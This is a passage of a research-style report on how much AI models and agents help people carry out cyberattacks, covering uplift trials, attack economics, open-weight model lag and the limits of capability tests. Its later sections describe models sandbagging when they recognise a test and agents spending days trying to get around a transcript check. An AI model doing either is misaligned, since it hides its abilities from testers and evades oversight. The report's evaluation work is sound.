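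The effect on motivation may not carry over to criminals, because someone who expects a ransom may persist without encouragement, while a volunteer loses little by giving up. Paskov and colleagues make the general point that volunteers' motives and incentives differ from those of real attackers. But a chatbot that makes hacking seem manageable could persuade more people to try it, and a trial with a fixed number of volunteers can't measure that.

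Safeguards also reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of them (about a fifth of the whole AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND found that refusals made participants less efficient, so the same people might have done better with an equally capable model that never refused.

### What a trial of this size can miss

A gain of 18 percentage points sounds large, but a small trial can easily produce one by luck. To see how easily, imagine two equally large skill tiers, each divided between AI and no AI. With 157 people, this gives about 40 per group. If roughly 30% of people finish the chain, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

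√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.10

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 20 percentage points. These group sizes and success rates are meant to illustrate the uncertainty, and the real ones may differ.

| Observed result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|
| Novices gain 18 points | −2 to +38 points |
| Technical participants gain 5 points | −15 to +25 points |
| Novices gain 13 points more than technical participants | −15 to +41 points |

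The last row has the widest range because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI helps novices more than technical people, although the speed figures show a difference in the same direction. Aguirre and colleagues also describe the evidence as limited.

A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't show that AI had no effect. If a chatbot raised novices' success rate from 21% to 39%, a trial with 40 people per group would detect the improvement only about 43% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 100 people per group. For a gain of 5 percentage points, the same chance would require about 1,300 per group. Few research teams can recruit that many people, and each participant would also need to spend eight hours hacking.

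The harder chains provide stronger evidence about the success rate. If none of 40 people with AI finished a chain, we could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 7%. But completion is a crude measure when almost everyone fails. A chatbot could have helped a novice get from the first question to the halfway point, and the completion rate would still be zero.

### The same challenges with a 2026 agent

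In June 2026, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process stopped responding.

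One model saved time and money because a different model had already made progress on its target. A real attacker could have the same advantage if the owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. But at least one run did not start from an untouched target, so its time and cost are probably too low for a fresh attack.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They also think that novices can exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Novices used to depend on exploit code prepared by more skilled people, but an agent can write and run such code on demand.

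The first conclusion goes slightly beyond what was tested, because no novices took part. The researchers had already run a trial on these challenges, so they were better able than a beginner to notice when an agent was stuck. The second conclusion is plausible for a target like Marlow's gateway, with a known flaw and nobody monitoring it. But the challenges had no active defenders, and capture-the-flag players know that a solution exists.

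#### Why this is not an uplift estimate

Measuring uplift requires comparing success rates with and without AI, but the retest had no control group. The control group from the earlier trial is a possible substitute, though it wasn't part of the same experiment. Almost nobody in that group finished the harder chains, so their chance of success with other tools alone was close to zero.

But we still don't know the first success rate, which is the share of novices who could install the agent, give it workable instructions and restart it when it hangs. If the agent then always succeeded, the uplift on the harder chains would be about 30 percentage points if 30% of novices could do this, and about 90 points if 90% could. Even 30 points would be far more than in 2025, when AI made almost no difference to whether people finished those chains. The retest is therefore good evidence that uplift on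 undefended challenges like these has become large, although we can't tell from it how large.

### Why both results can be true

The retest used newer models and ran them as agents. In the trial, people had to ask a chatbot the right questions, carry out its suggestions and notice when those suggestions failed, whereas an agent does most of this itself. Because RAND changed both the model and the way it was used, its two studies can't show how much each change contributed.

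A hacking contest at a university gives some evidence about the second change. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant and studied the 2,299 messages in their conversations. The contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 new challenges, so nobody could have memorised the answers. Contestants often limited how well the assistant performed by writing vague prompts or leaving out information it needed. Less experienced contestants sometimes repeated a request in the hope of a better answer.

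Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. Because this is the best of 12 results, it overstates what someone who chose one combination in advance could expect. With weaker models, all the agent software performed similarly badly, which suggests that both the model and the way of using it matter.

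The study did not randomly assign anyone to work without AI, so it can't measure uplift either. But it helps reconcile RAND's results. A chatbot may have much of the necessary knowledge and still give a novice little uplift, because the novice doesn't know what to ask. An agent can give the same novice a large uplift because it needs less instruction.

Several contestants said the assistant's ethical restrictions were their biggest frustration, but the autonomous agents did not have the same trouble. Tang and colleagues suspect that some contestants misunderstood why the AI had failed. If so, novices may blame safeguards for some failures that better prompts would have fixed, and refusal counts that rely on users' memories could be too high.

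### Other studies of people hacking with AI

#### Meta's early test

Before releasing Llama 3 in 2024, Meta tested how much the model helped people with hacking challenges. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which involved 62 Meta employees, half of them experts. Each person worked for an hour with a search engine, then for an hour with both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The study found no significant uplift from the model and only marginal benefits for novices.

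The order of the two hours makes this result hard to interpret. Regardless of AI, people might do better in the second hour because of practice, or worse because of fatigue. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, because success rates varied so much and there were so many possible confounding factors. The study is now mostly of historical interest because the model is more than two years old.

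#### Novices and experts reading unfamiliar code

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on one skill that attackers need, reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The researchers recruited 24 novices and 24 experts during 2024 and 2025. Each person analysed two programs, with AI help on one chosen at random.

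With AI, the novices' comprehension rate rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. This rate is a person's score for understanding the program divided by the time taken, so it could double if people understood twice as much or worked twice as fast. The rise doesn't mean that twice as many people succeeded, and it isn't comparable with RAND's 18 percentage points.

The experts' rate barely changed. The AI sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, and some experts lost time on them. It was most useful for recognising well-known algorithms, which people could identify up to 2.4 times faster. Experts can already do this well from memory, so it makes sense that novices gained more.

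The experiment is too narrow to show that AI doesn't help experts in general. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on two small programs, and experts who can read the code gain little from having it explained. An expert with a 2026 agent could benefit in a different way, by having it examine a hundred programs at once.

#### What the newer models do on the same programs

Some of the same researchers later gave those two programs to autonomous agents. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models five times on each program and scored their write-ups on seven points of understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on both programs, in the sense that statistical tests ruled out a shortfall of more than one point. That is a fairly generous margin on a seven-point scale.

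Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Having a free alternative like this affects measurements of other models' uplift because it raises the success rate in the comparison group.

As in RAND's retest, the agents worked without a human partner, so the study can't show whether an expert with an agent does better than either alone, or whether a novice would only hinder the agent. Both programs were also small enough for an agent to read almost in full, which would not be possible with many larger ones.

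#### Contests where teams chose their own tools

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. Among the AI teams, 73.3% solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

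The pattern fits the idea that AI helps weaker hackers more. But people who build or configure an AI agent for a contest may be more skilled or motivated than the average entrant, and some of the 3.2-fold advantage could come from their skill or motivation rather than from the AI. The organiser also sells cybersecurity training, so it has some commercial interest in the comparison.

A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), followed one novice for almost a year while they learned to use CAI, one of the agent scaffolds that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared. It compared the novice's performance on five challenges with that of 29 earlier contestants. A study like this can show how a beginner learns and where the tool is confusing, but with only one participant, it can't separate the tool's benefit from that person's talent.

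### The missing trial with 2026 agents

No research group appears to have published a randomised trial of human attackers, novice or expert, using 2026 agents. Evidence on experts is especially limited, because RAND's trial involved people below expert level, and Meta's study and the reverse-engineering experiment used older models. Unpublished trials may exist, since 3 of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were not expected to become public, for commercial or security reasons.

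One obstacle is how long these trials take. RAND's trial took about five months to run, and another four passed before publication. By then, Mythos Preview had already completed AISI's 32-step network attack. The model being tested can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a planned cybersecurity study had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

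Control groups are also getting harder to form. METR began a second trial with programmers in August 2025, but more and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial will probably underestimate AI's effect. METR judged the data unreliable partly for this reason and is redesigning the experiment. A hacking trial could easily have the same problem, and volunteers in its control group might secretly use AI.

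However, precision may be less of a problem than it was in 2025. If 5% of novices finished a challenge without AI and 60% finished it with an agent, a trial with 40 people in each group would show an uplift of 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. A trial of RAND's size would then be more than large enough to detect the difference, but it would need harder challenges. Otherwise, an agent might solve every challenge for every participant, and the results would mostly reflect whether participants could install the agent. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

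## What turns an intrusion into a significant attack

A novice using a 2026 AI agent can probably break into an unpatched server, but most break-ins harm only one organisation, and some earn the intruder nothing. Whether AI leads to more significant attacks also depends on what an attempt costs, how many targets attackers can afford to try, which ones they choose, and how quickly defenders fix their systems.

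### The expensive stages of an attack

Attackers gain little if AI speeds up a stage that already required few resources. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked which stages require the most resources from attackers. They call these stages *bottlenecks*.

They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by people in over 20 countries. Many of these were requests for help with a single job, such as researching a known flaw, so the figure is not a count of attacks. From these and Google's incident records, they chose seven typical attack chains:

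- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so the list is not a neutral sample.

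Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated what it would take, without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the total resources.

| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
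|---|---:|---:|
| Weaponisation (building the exploit or malware) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing or encrypting data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

The share for actions on objectives, in the third row, depends heavily on SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that spread through a software company's updates. Without that case, the share falls to 11%.

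These shares limit how much AI can save by helping with one stage. If AI made weaponisation free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If it made both weaponisation and reconnaissance ten times cheaper, the attack would cost about half as much. Making the whole attack ten times cheaper would require savings at nearly every stage, which is why agents that can carry out a long chain of stages matter so much.

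Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11. Its success rate was highest, at 40%, on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and lowest, at about 6%, on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That conclusion is now out of date for exploit writing, the most expensive stage, because AI models got much better at it in 2026. The cost estimates are less dated than the test scores, though they come from only ten people at one company.

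### When a cheap attempt pays

An attacker's return from a campaign is roughly

N × (pV − c)

where N is the number of targets, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attempt. An attempt is worthwhile if pV is greater than c.

Suppose a ransomware gang pays people $2,000 for each attempt, and an AI agent could do the same work equally well for $100. The $100 figure is plausible, given what AISI paid for runs on its simulated networks. The other numbers in this example are invented.

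| Targets | N | p | V | Return at c = $2,000 | Return at c = $100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large companies | 500 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $4 million | $4.95 million |
| Medium-sized firms | 5,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $0 | $9.5 million |
| Small firms | 100,000 | 3% | $10,000 | −$170 million | $20 million |

The agent is no better at hacking than the people it replaces, and the gang earns only about a quarter more from large companies. But small firms, which nobody would have attacked before, become the most profitable group. The gang would break into about 3,000 of them, compared with five large companies.

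Such a campaign could do a lot of damage even if no single attack in it met the official US definition of significant. However, V is the value to the attacker, which can be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. A small town's water utility may be unable to pay much of a ransom, but thousands of people drink its water. Its lack of money gave it some protection when attempts were expensive.

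Meserole similarly told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that this will probably change as attacks become easier to automate. If he is right, AI could contribute to significant attacks without outperforming human hackers.

The formula leaves out several limits on a mass campaign. Stolen data may sell for less when there is more of it, early victims can warn later ones, and a gang that attacks 100,000 firms attracts more police attention than one that attacks 500. The formula also fits spies less well than criminals. A state that badly wants a foreign ministry's files will pay for skilled people anyway, although Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations suggests that spies value cheap attempts too.

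### Turning access into money or physical damage

Breaking in earns no money by itself. The gang still has to work out what it has stolen, negotiate, and collect the ransom without getting caught. If this work costs k per successful break-in, the return becomes N × (p(V − k) − c).

If k is $7,000, a break-in at a small firm is worth only $3,000, and an attempt is worth 3% of that, or $90. The agent costs $100, so the gang would again leave small firms alone. Cheap break-ins therefore make small firms worth attacking only if turning a break-in into money is also cheap.

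AI already seems to help attackers sort what they steal. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an internet-exposed server where an automated system organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including keys to cloud and AI services. Rodriguez and colleagues also found attackers using AI to identify sensitive documents in large collections. Evidence that agents can make money from attacks is weaker. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point investigated earned nothing, though that is only one campaign.

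To cause physical damage, an attacker must understand the machinery as well as the network. Models used to fail at this in simulations, but a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's unmonitored Cooling Tower range. The best-documented AI campaigns of 2026 ended in stolen data rather than damaged machinery, so there is still little evidence about how an agent would handle real equipment and the people who run it.

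AI has also made less difference to staying hidden. Google's analysts write that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". According to TechRadar, they expect stealthy espionage groups to use such tools selectively because the tools are easy to detect and produce false information. This weakness matters most in long operations, since a gang that can encrypt a network within hours has less need to hide than a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for months. Help Net Security reports that Google expects stealth to improve as well.

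### How soon attackers can download similar skills

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's users or enforce its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag closed frontier models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag is the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of an older closed model that performs about as well.

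The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These gaps apply to the leading open-weight model rather than to open-weight models in general, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven behind on the network.

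When models are improving quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in skill. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model 4 to 7 months behind could handle tasks only about 36% to 56% as long as those the leading model can handle.

AISI's estimate relies on only a few cyber ranges, and AISI did not try hard to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they look. More importantly, the closed models in the comparison predate the jump that AISI saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump on a similar schedule.

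The next major open-weight model, Kimi K3, had mixed results. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, and AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after AISI announced the first success by any model. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16, which suggests a lag of about five months.

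Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not block its attempts. Attackers may therefore get an open model that can move through a weak network well before they get one that can reliably break well-defended software.

Open models are also cheap. At advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost AISI $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang attacking thousands of firms might reasonably prefer the cheaper model, even though it is weaker.

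Developers can narrow the lag through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Distillation has many legitimate uses, and the narrowing that AISI measured is not evidence that any particular developer copied a rival.

### Stolen accounts and restricted programmes

Attackers can steal access to the best closed models. In *LLMjacking*, an attacker breaks into an organisation's cloud account and uses its AI models at the organisation's expense. According to Help Net Security, Google reported that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. In one incident, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the stolen credentials.

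Underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers" resell such access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. The median Zero Energy run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $7 at the lowest price and $1,800 at the highest. AISI estimated that run's cost at $168, so some buyers pay well above the official price. They may be paying for anonymity or for models with weakened safeguards. Cheap offers may be for much weaker models.

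Stealing access to models appeals to criminals because, as Google notes, the cost of the best models and of computing power is one of their main barriers. But a thief who uses a closed model still sends requests to a company that can detect and block them, so stolen access is less dependable for a long campaign than a downloaded model.

Developers also limit who can use their most capable models, or who can use them with fewer safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber, which is for trusted security practitioners. The general aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

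How well restricted access works depends on what other developers do. UK AISI and CAISI note that four publicly released closed models had already solved The Last Ones, although the testers had turned off safeguards that the public versions have. A developer also has to decide how many people to admit, since a small programme leaves out many defenders and a large one is easier for an attacker to join. Marlow Freight's administrator would probably never qualify, but he could benefit if the gateway's maker did.

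Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, while anyone with an open-weight model could keep using it.

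### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Software makers can search their code for flaws before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. One fix can also protect millions of users. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever once developers use it routinely, but warns of a "critical window of risk" until then. He runs Google Cloud's security products business, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

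According to Meserole, besides finding flaws, defenders can use AI to write and test patches, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI does not yet give attackers access to systems whose basic security is sound. The Zero Energy results make this less certain, although that network was simulated, undefended and misconfigured.

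AI-driven discovery of flaws may favour attackers, because a patch helps them find the flaw but protects only organisations that have installed it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes how an AI research agent called Hacktron, doing defensive research, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within a week. The PaperCut campaign began just as quickly, but the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw fully.

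A simple model shows how much an early exploit helps attackers. Suppose the share of unpatched machines halves every 43 days, and attackers can reach any unpatched machine once they have an exploit.

| Time for half of machines to get the patch | Exploit ready after | Machines still unpatched then | Average exposure per machine |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 43 days | 30 days | 62% | 38 days |
| 43 days | 4 days | 94% | 58 days |
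| 10 days | 4 days | 76% | 11 days |

Getting the exploit 26 days earlier raises exposure by about half. But if defenders cut their patching time from 43 days to 10, exposure would fall by about four-fifths, even with the early exploit. Real patching is worse than in this model, because some owners never install the update. The comparison still suggests that defenders have more to gain from patching quickly than attackers have from writing exploits quickly.

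Administrators also don't have to fix every vulnerability at once. Google found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, so an administrator who knows which ones they are can fix them first. AI can make them harder to identify by producing convincing exploits that don't work. After two flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, were patched in October, security teams had to check hundreds of supposed exploits posted online that did not work.

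AI is likely to help defenders most where updates are automatic, and attackers most where each owner has to install the fix. Big cloud providers often repair flaws found by AI directly on their own servers, so their customers do not have to do anything. The maker of Marlow's gateway has to wait for thousands of busy administrators to install its fixes. Attackers already often break in through devices like it. Gateways and other devices at the edge of a network, together with security appliances, accounted for 14% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

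### What the counts of exploited flaws show

If AI is already helping attackers a lot, we might expect them to exploit more flaws in total, and Google's figures show an increase.

| Google's count | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days exploited, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 |

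Most of the evidence for a sharp rise in zero-days comes from August 2026, when attackers exploited 22. They exploited an average of 11 a month over the eight months through August, so the average for the first seven was only nine or ten. That is not far above earlier years. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gives totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, or between 6.5 and 8.3 a month.

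August had too many zero-days for ordinary random variation to explain. If zero-days arrived independently at an average of 9.4 a month, 22 or more would arrive in only about one month in 3,000. But they do not arrive independently, because one campaign can use several flaws and one company can disclose several at once. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) quotes Google's own warning that disclosure schedules and bursts of attacks can easily affect the monthly counts.

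The larger increase appears to be in n-days. Excluding zero-days, the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. We would expect this if AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits, and Google considers that possible. But Google has no evidence of how attackers developed most of these exploits, and there are several other possible explanations.

More disclosures of software flaws give attackers more to choose from. Monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Defenders using AI may have caused some of this growth, in which case AI could increase attacks even if no attacker used it. Some of the growth is only administrative. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* explains that automated numbering can inflate the total, and cites about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none linked to a known zero-day attack.

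Attackers can also find more flaws without AI. Computer Weekly reports that the group Warp Panda targeted companies' source code and development documents, which could help it find new zero-days. Researchers might also have become better at detecting attacks. The counts cover only what Google knows about, so they would miss AI-assisted zero-days that nobody has noticed. The Google Threat Intelligence Group says the counts may change as past incidents come to light.

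Public vulnerability records have no standard label for AI involvement, which makes these causes hard to separate. Google describes the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would be a poor measure of harm. The PaperCut campaign used two flaws to hit hundreds of organisations, while a spy might use a zero-day against one person. If AI mainly makes it easier to attack more targets with the same flaws, the number of victims could rise sharply with little change in the number of exploited flaws.

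## What capability evaluations show about real targets

Companies and governments usually have to decide how to release a new model, or how to protect a network from it, before incident counts are available. They rely mostly on tests in which a model attacks a target built or offered for the purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 12 attempts. How far that result applies to real companies depends on what the test left out.

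### Five claims that people run together

Somebody who says that AI "can hack companies" may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What the next claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves isolated tasks | Capture-the-flag tasks | A long attack whose steps depend on one another |
| It completes an attack on an undefended network | Cyber ranges | Defenders who investigate alerts and remove intruders |
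| It succeeds against active defenders | Ranges with a response team; authorised tests on live networks | A comparison with what attackers can do without it |
| It gives attackers more than they had | Trials with a control group | Evidence of how many attackers use it, and against whom |
| Harm rises | Records of incidents and losses, compared with what would have happened anyway | – |

Isolated tasks leave out much of what makes an intrusion hard. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI started building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of its attempts at isolated exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but averaged only 59% on long scenarios, up from 27% for Sol.

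Completing an attack on a range, in turn, is only part of attacking a real company:

P(success) = P(getting in) × P(completing the route once inside) × P(nobody stops it in time)

Zero Energy measured only the chance of completing the route, because a router error gave the agents a position inside the network and no security team was on duty. As a hypothetical example, suppose that chance is 100%, but the agent can get into only 30% of companies, and in 40% of those nobody stops it in time. It would then succeed at 12% of companies. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI likewise says that an attacker would still have to obtain initial access, avoid or outpace any security team, and deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

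For some targets, the lack of defenders is realistic. Marlow Freight, for example, has only one administrator, who goes home at night. The missing security team is therefore a serious objection to applying the results to a bank, but a much weaker one for a haulage firm. Peter Haigh of the NCSC also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

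Even if a model beat active defenders, that wouldn't show that attackers had gained anything, because skilled people already break into defended networks. We would need to know who can now succeed who couldn't before, or how much less time, money or effort success now takes. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

The claims don't have to come true in the order the table lists them. RAND's retest suggests that agents help novices a lot on undefended challenges, whether or not the same agents could beat a security team. Harm could rise through thousands of break-ins at firms without one, so the lack of defenders in a test doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low.

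### How tests understate what a model can do

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the best performance out of a model. Weak elicitation understates what the model could do for an attacker who spent months adjusting its prompts and tools. In AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, for example, the testers had not tuned the open models for the tasks.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that AISI's ranges can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan. The distinction matters because a better scaffold can help, as Incalmo did, when an agent loses track of its plan, but a simple memory aid won't supply an exploit the model can't write.

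Token limits can also hold a model back. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. At least one real group, Vapor Panda, has used far more than that in a single intrusion.

A test that records only success or failure can also hide progress. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how FrontierCyber reduces this problem with tripwires. For example, Irregular might install an app with a unique name on a phone and ask the model to attack the phone through its browser. The browser should not reveal which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably bypassed one of the browser's restrictions. It earns partial credit for this even if it never reaches the final goal.

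According to Engadget, AISI said after Zero Energy that the new behaviour it had seen led it to believe the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it had reported. The models had already succeeded in every completed run, so any ability beyond what AISI reported would have to appear as greater speed, lower cost or success on harder networks.

### How the same tests overstate the danger

On most cyber ranges, an agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. It can try every password and scan every machine, which might get it removed from a real network within minutes. But an agent with no reason to avoid detection may not try to, so setting off alarms on a range is weak evidence that it can't avoid them. Adding defenders would lower success rates, though perhaps by less than the agent's behaviour on undefended ranges suggests.

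Published solutions can inflate a score, because the model may have read them in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. Still, the 39% score is a better guide to how well the model would exploit flaws revealed by future patches.

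Even in a test on real software, a model with web access can look up the answer once somebody publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore compares FrontierCyber scores only within the same dated snapshot.

Switching off safeguards raises scores too, and AISI acknowledges that its tests without safeguards do not reflect how the public accesses the models. The results are a good guide to what someone who stole a model's weights could do, but not to what an ordinary customer could do. Some attackers will fall in between because they can bypass some of the safeguards.

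These errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose a model completes a range in 30% of attempts with a token limit and would complete it in 60% without one. Suppose also that a real company's security team would stop two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so only 20% of attempts would succeed there. The published figure of 30% would then understate the model's skill and overstate how often it would break into the company.

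### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might also follow its instructions more carefully than it otherwise would, which makes the results of tests for unsanctioned behaviour look more reassuring than they should. Or it might keep trying for longer because tests usually have a solution, and so do better than it would in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get around a check on their transcripts that did not exist, which shows how strongly a belief about a test can affect behaviour.

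A model can hide a skill by sandbagging, so its failures are less informative than its successes. If it writes a working exploit, it either has the skill or found a way to cheat. If it repeatedly fails on a cyber range, that might mean it can't do the task, lacked the right tools or held back. Testers can look for sandbagging by giving the model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. This is difficult with hacking because a request to attack an unfamiliar network is itself a fairly obvious sign.

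### What ten or twelve attempts can show

Long attacks are slow to run, so testers often make only about ten attempts per model. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures in a row, the upper bound on the true success rate is 26%. Similarly, after n successes in a row, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for twelve successes. The next table gives one-sided 95% bounds for results from AISI's ranges.

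| Result | Lowest compatible rate | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones: 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Mythos Preview in April, The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy: 11 of 11 | 76% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% |

Ten failed attempts in an evaluation are weak evidence of safety if attackers can try many targets. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, yet a gang that used it against 1,000 similar networks could expect to compromise about 100 of them.

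The ranges for Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview overlap, so their completion counts alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more useful because it includes progress in unsuccessful runs.

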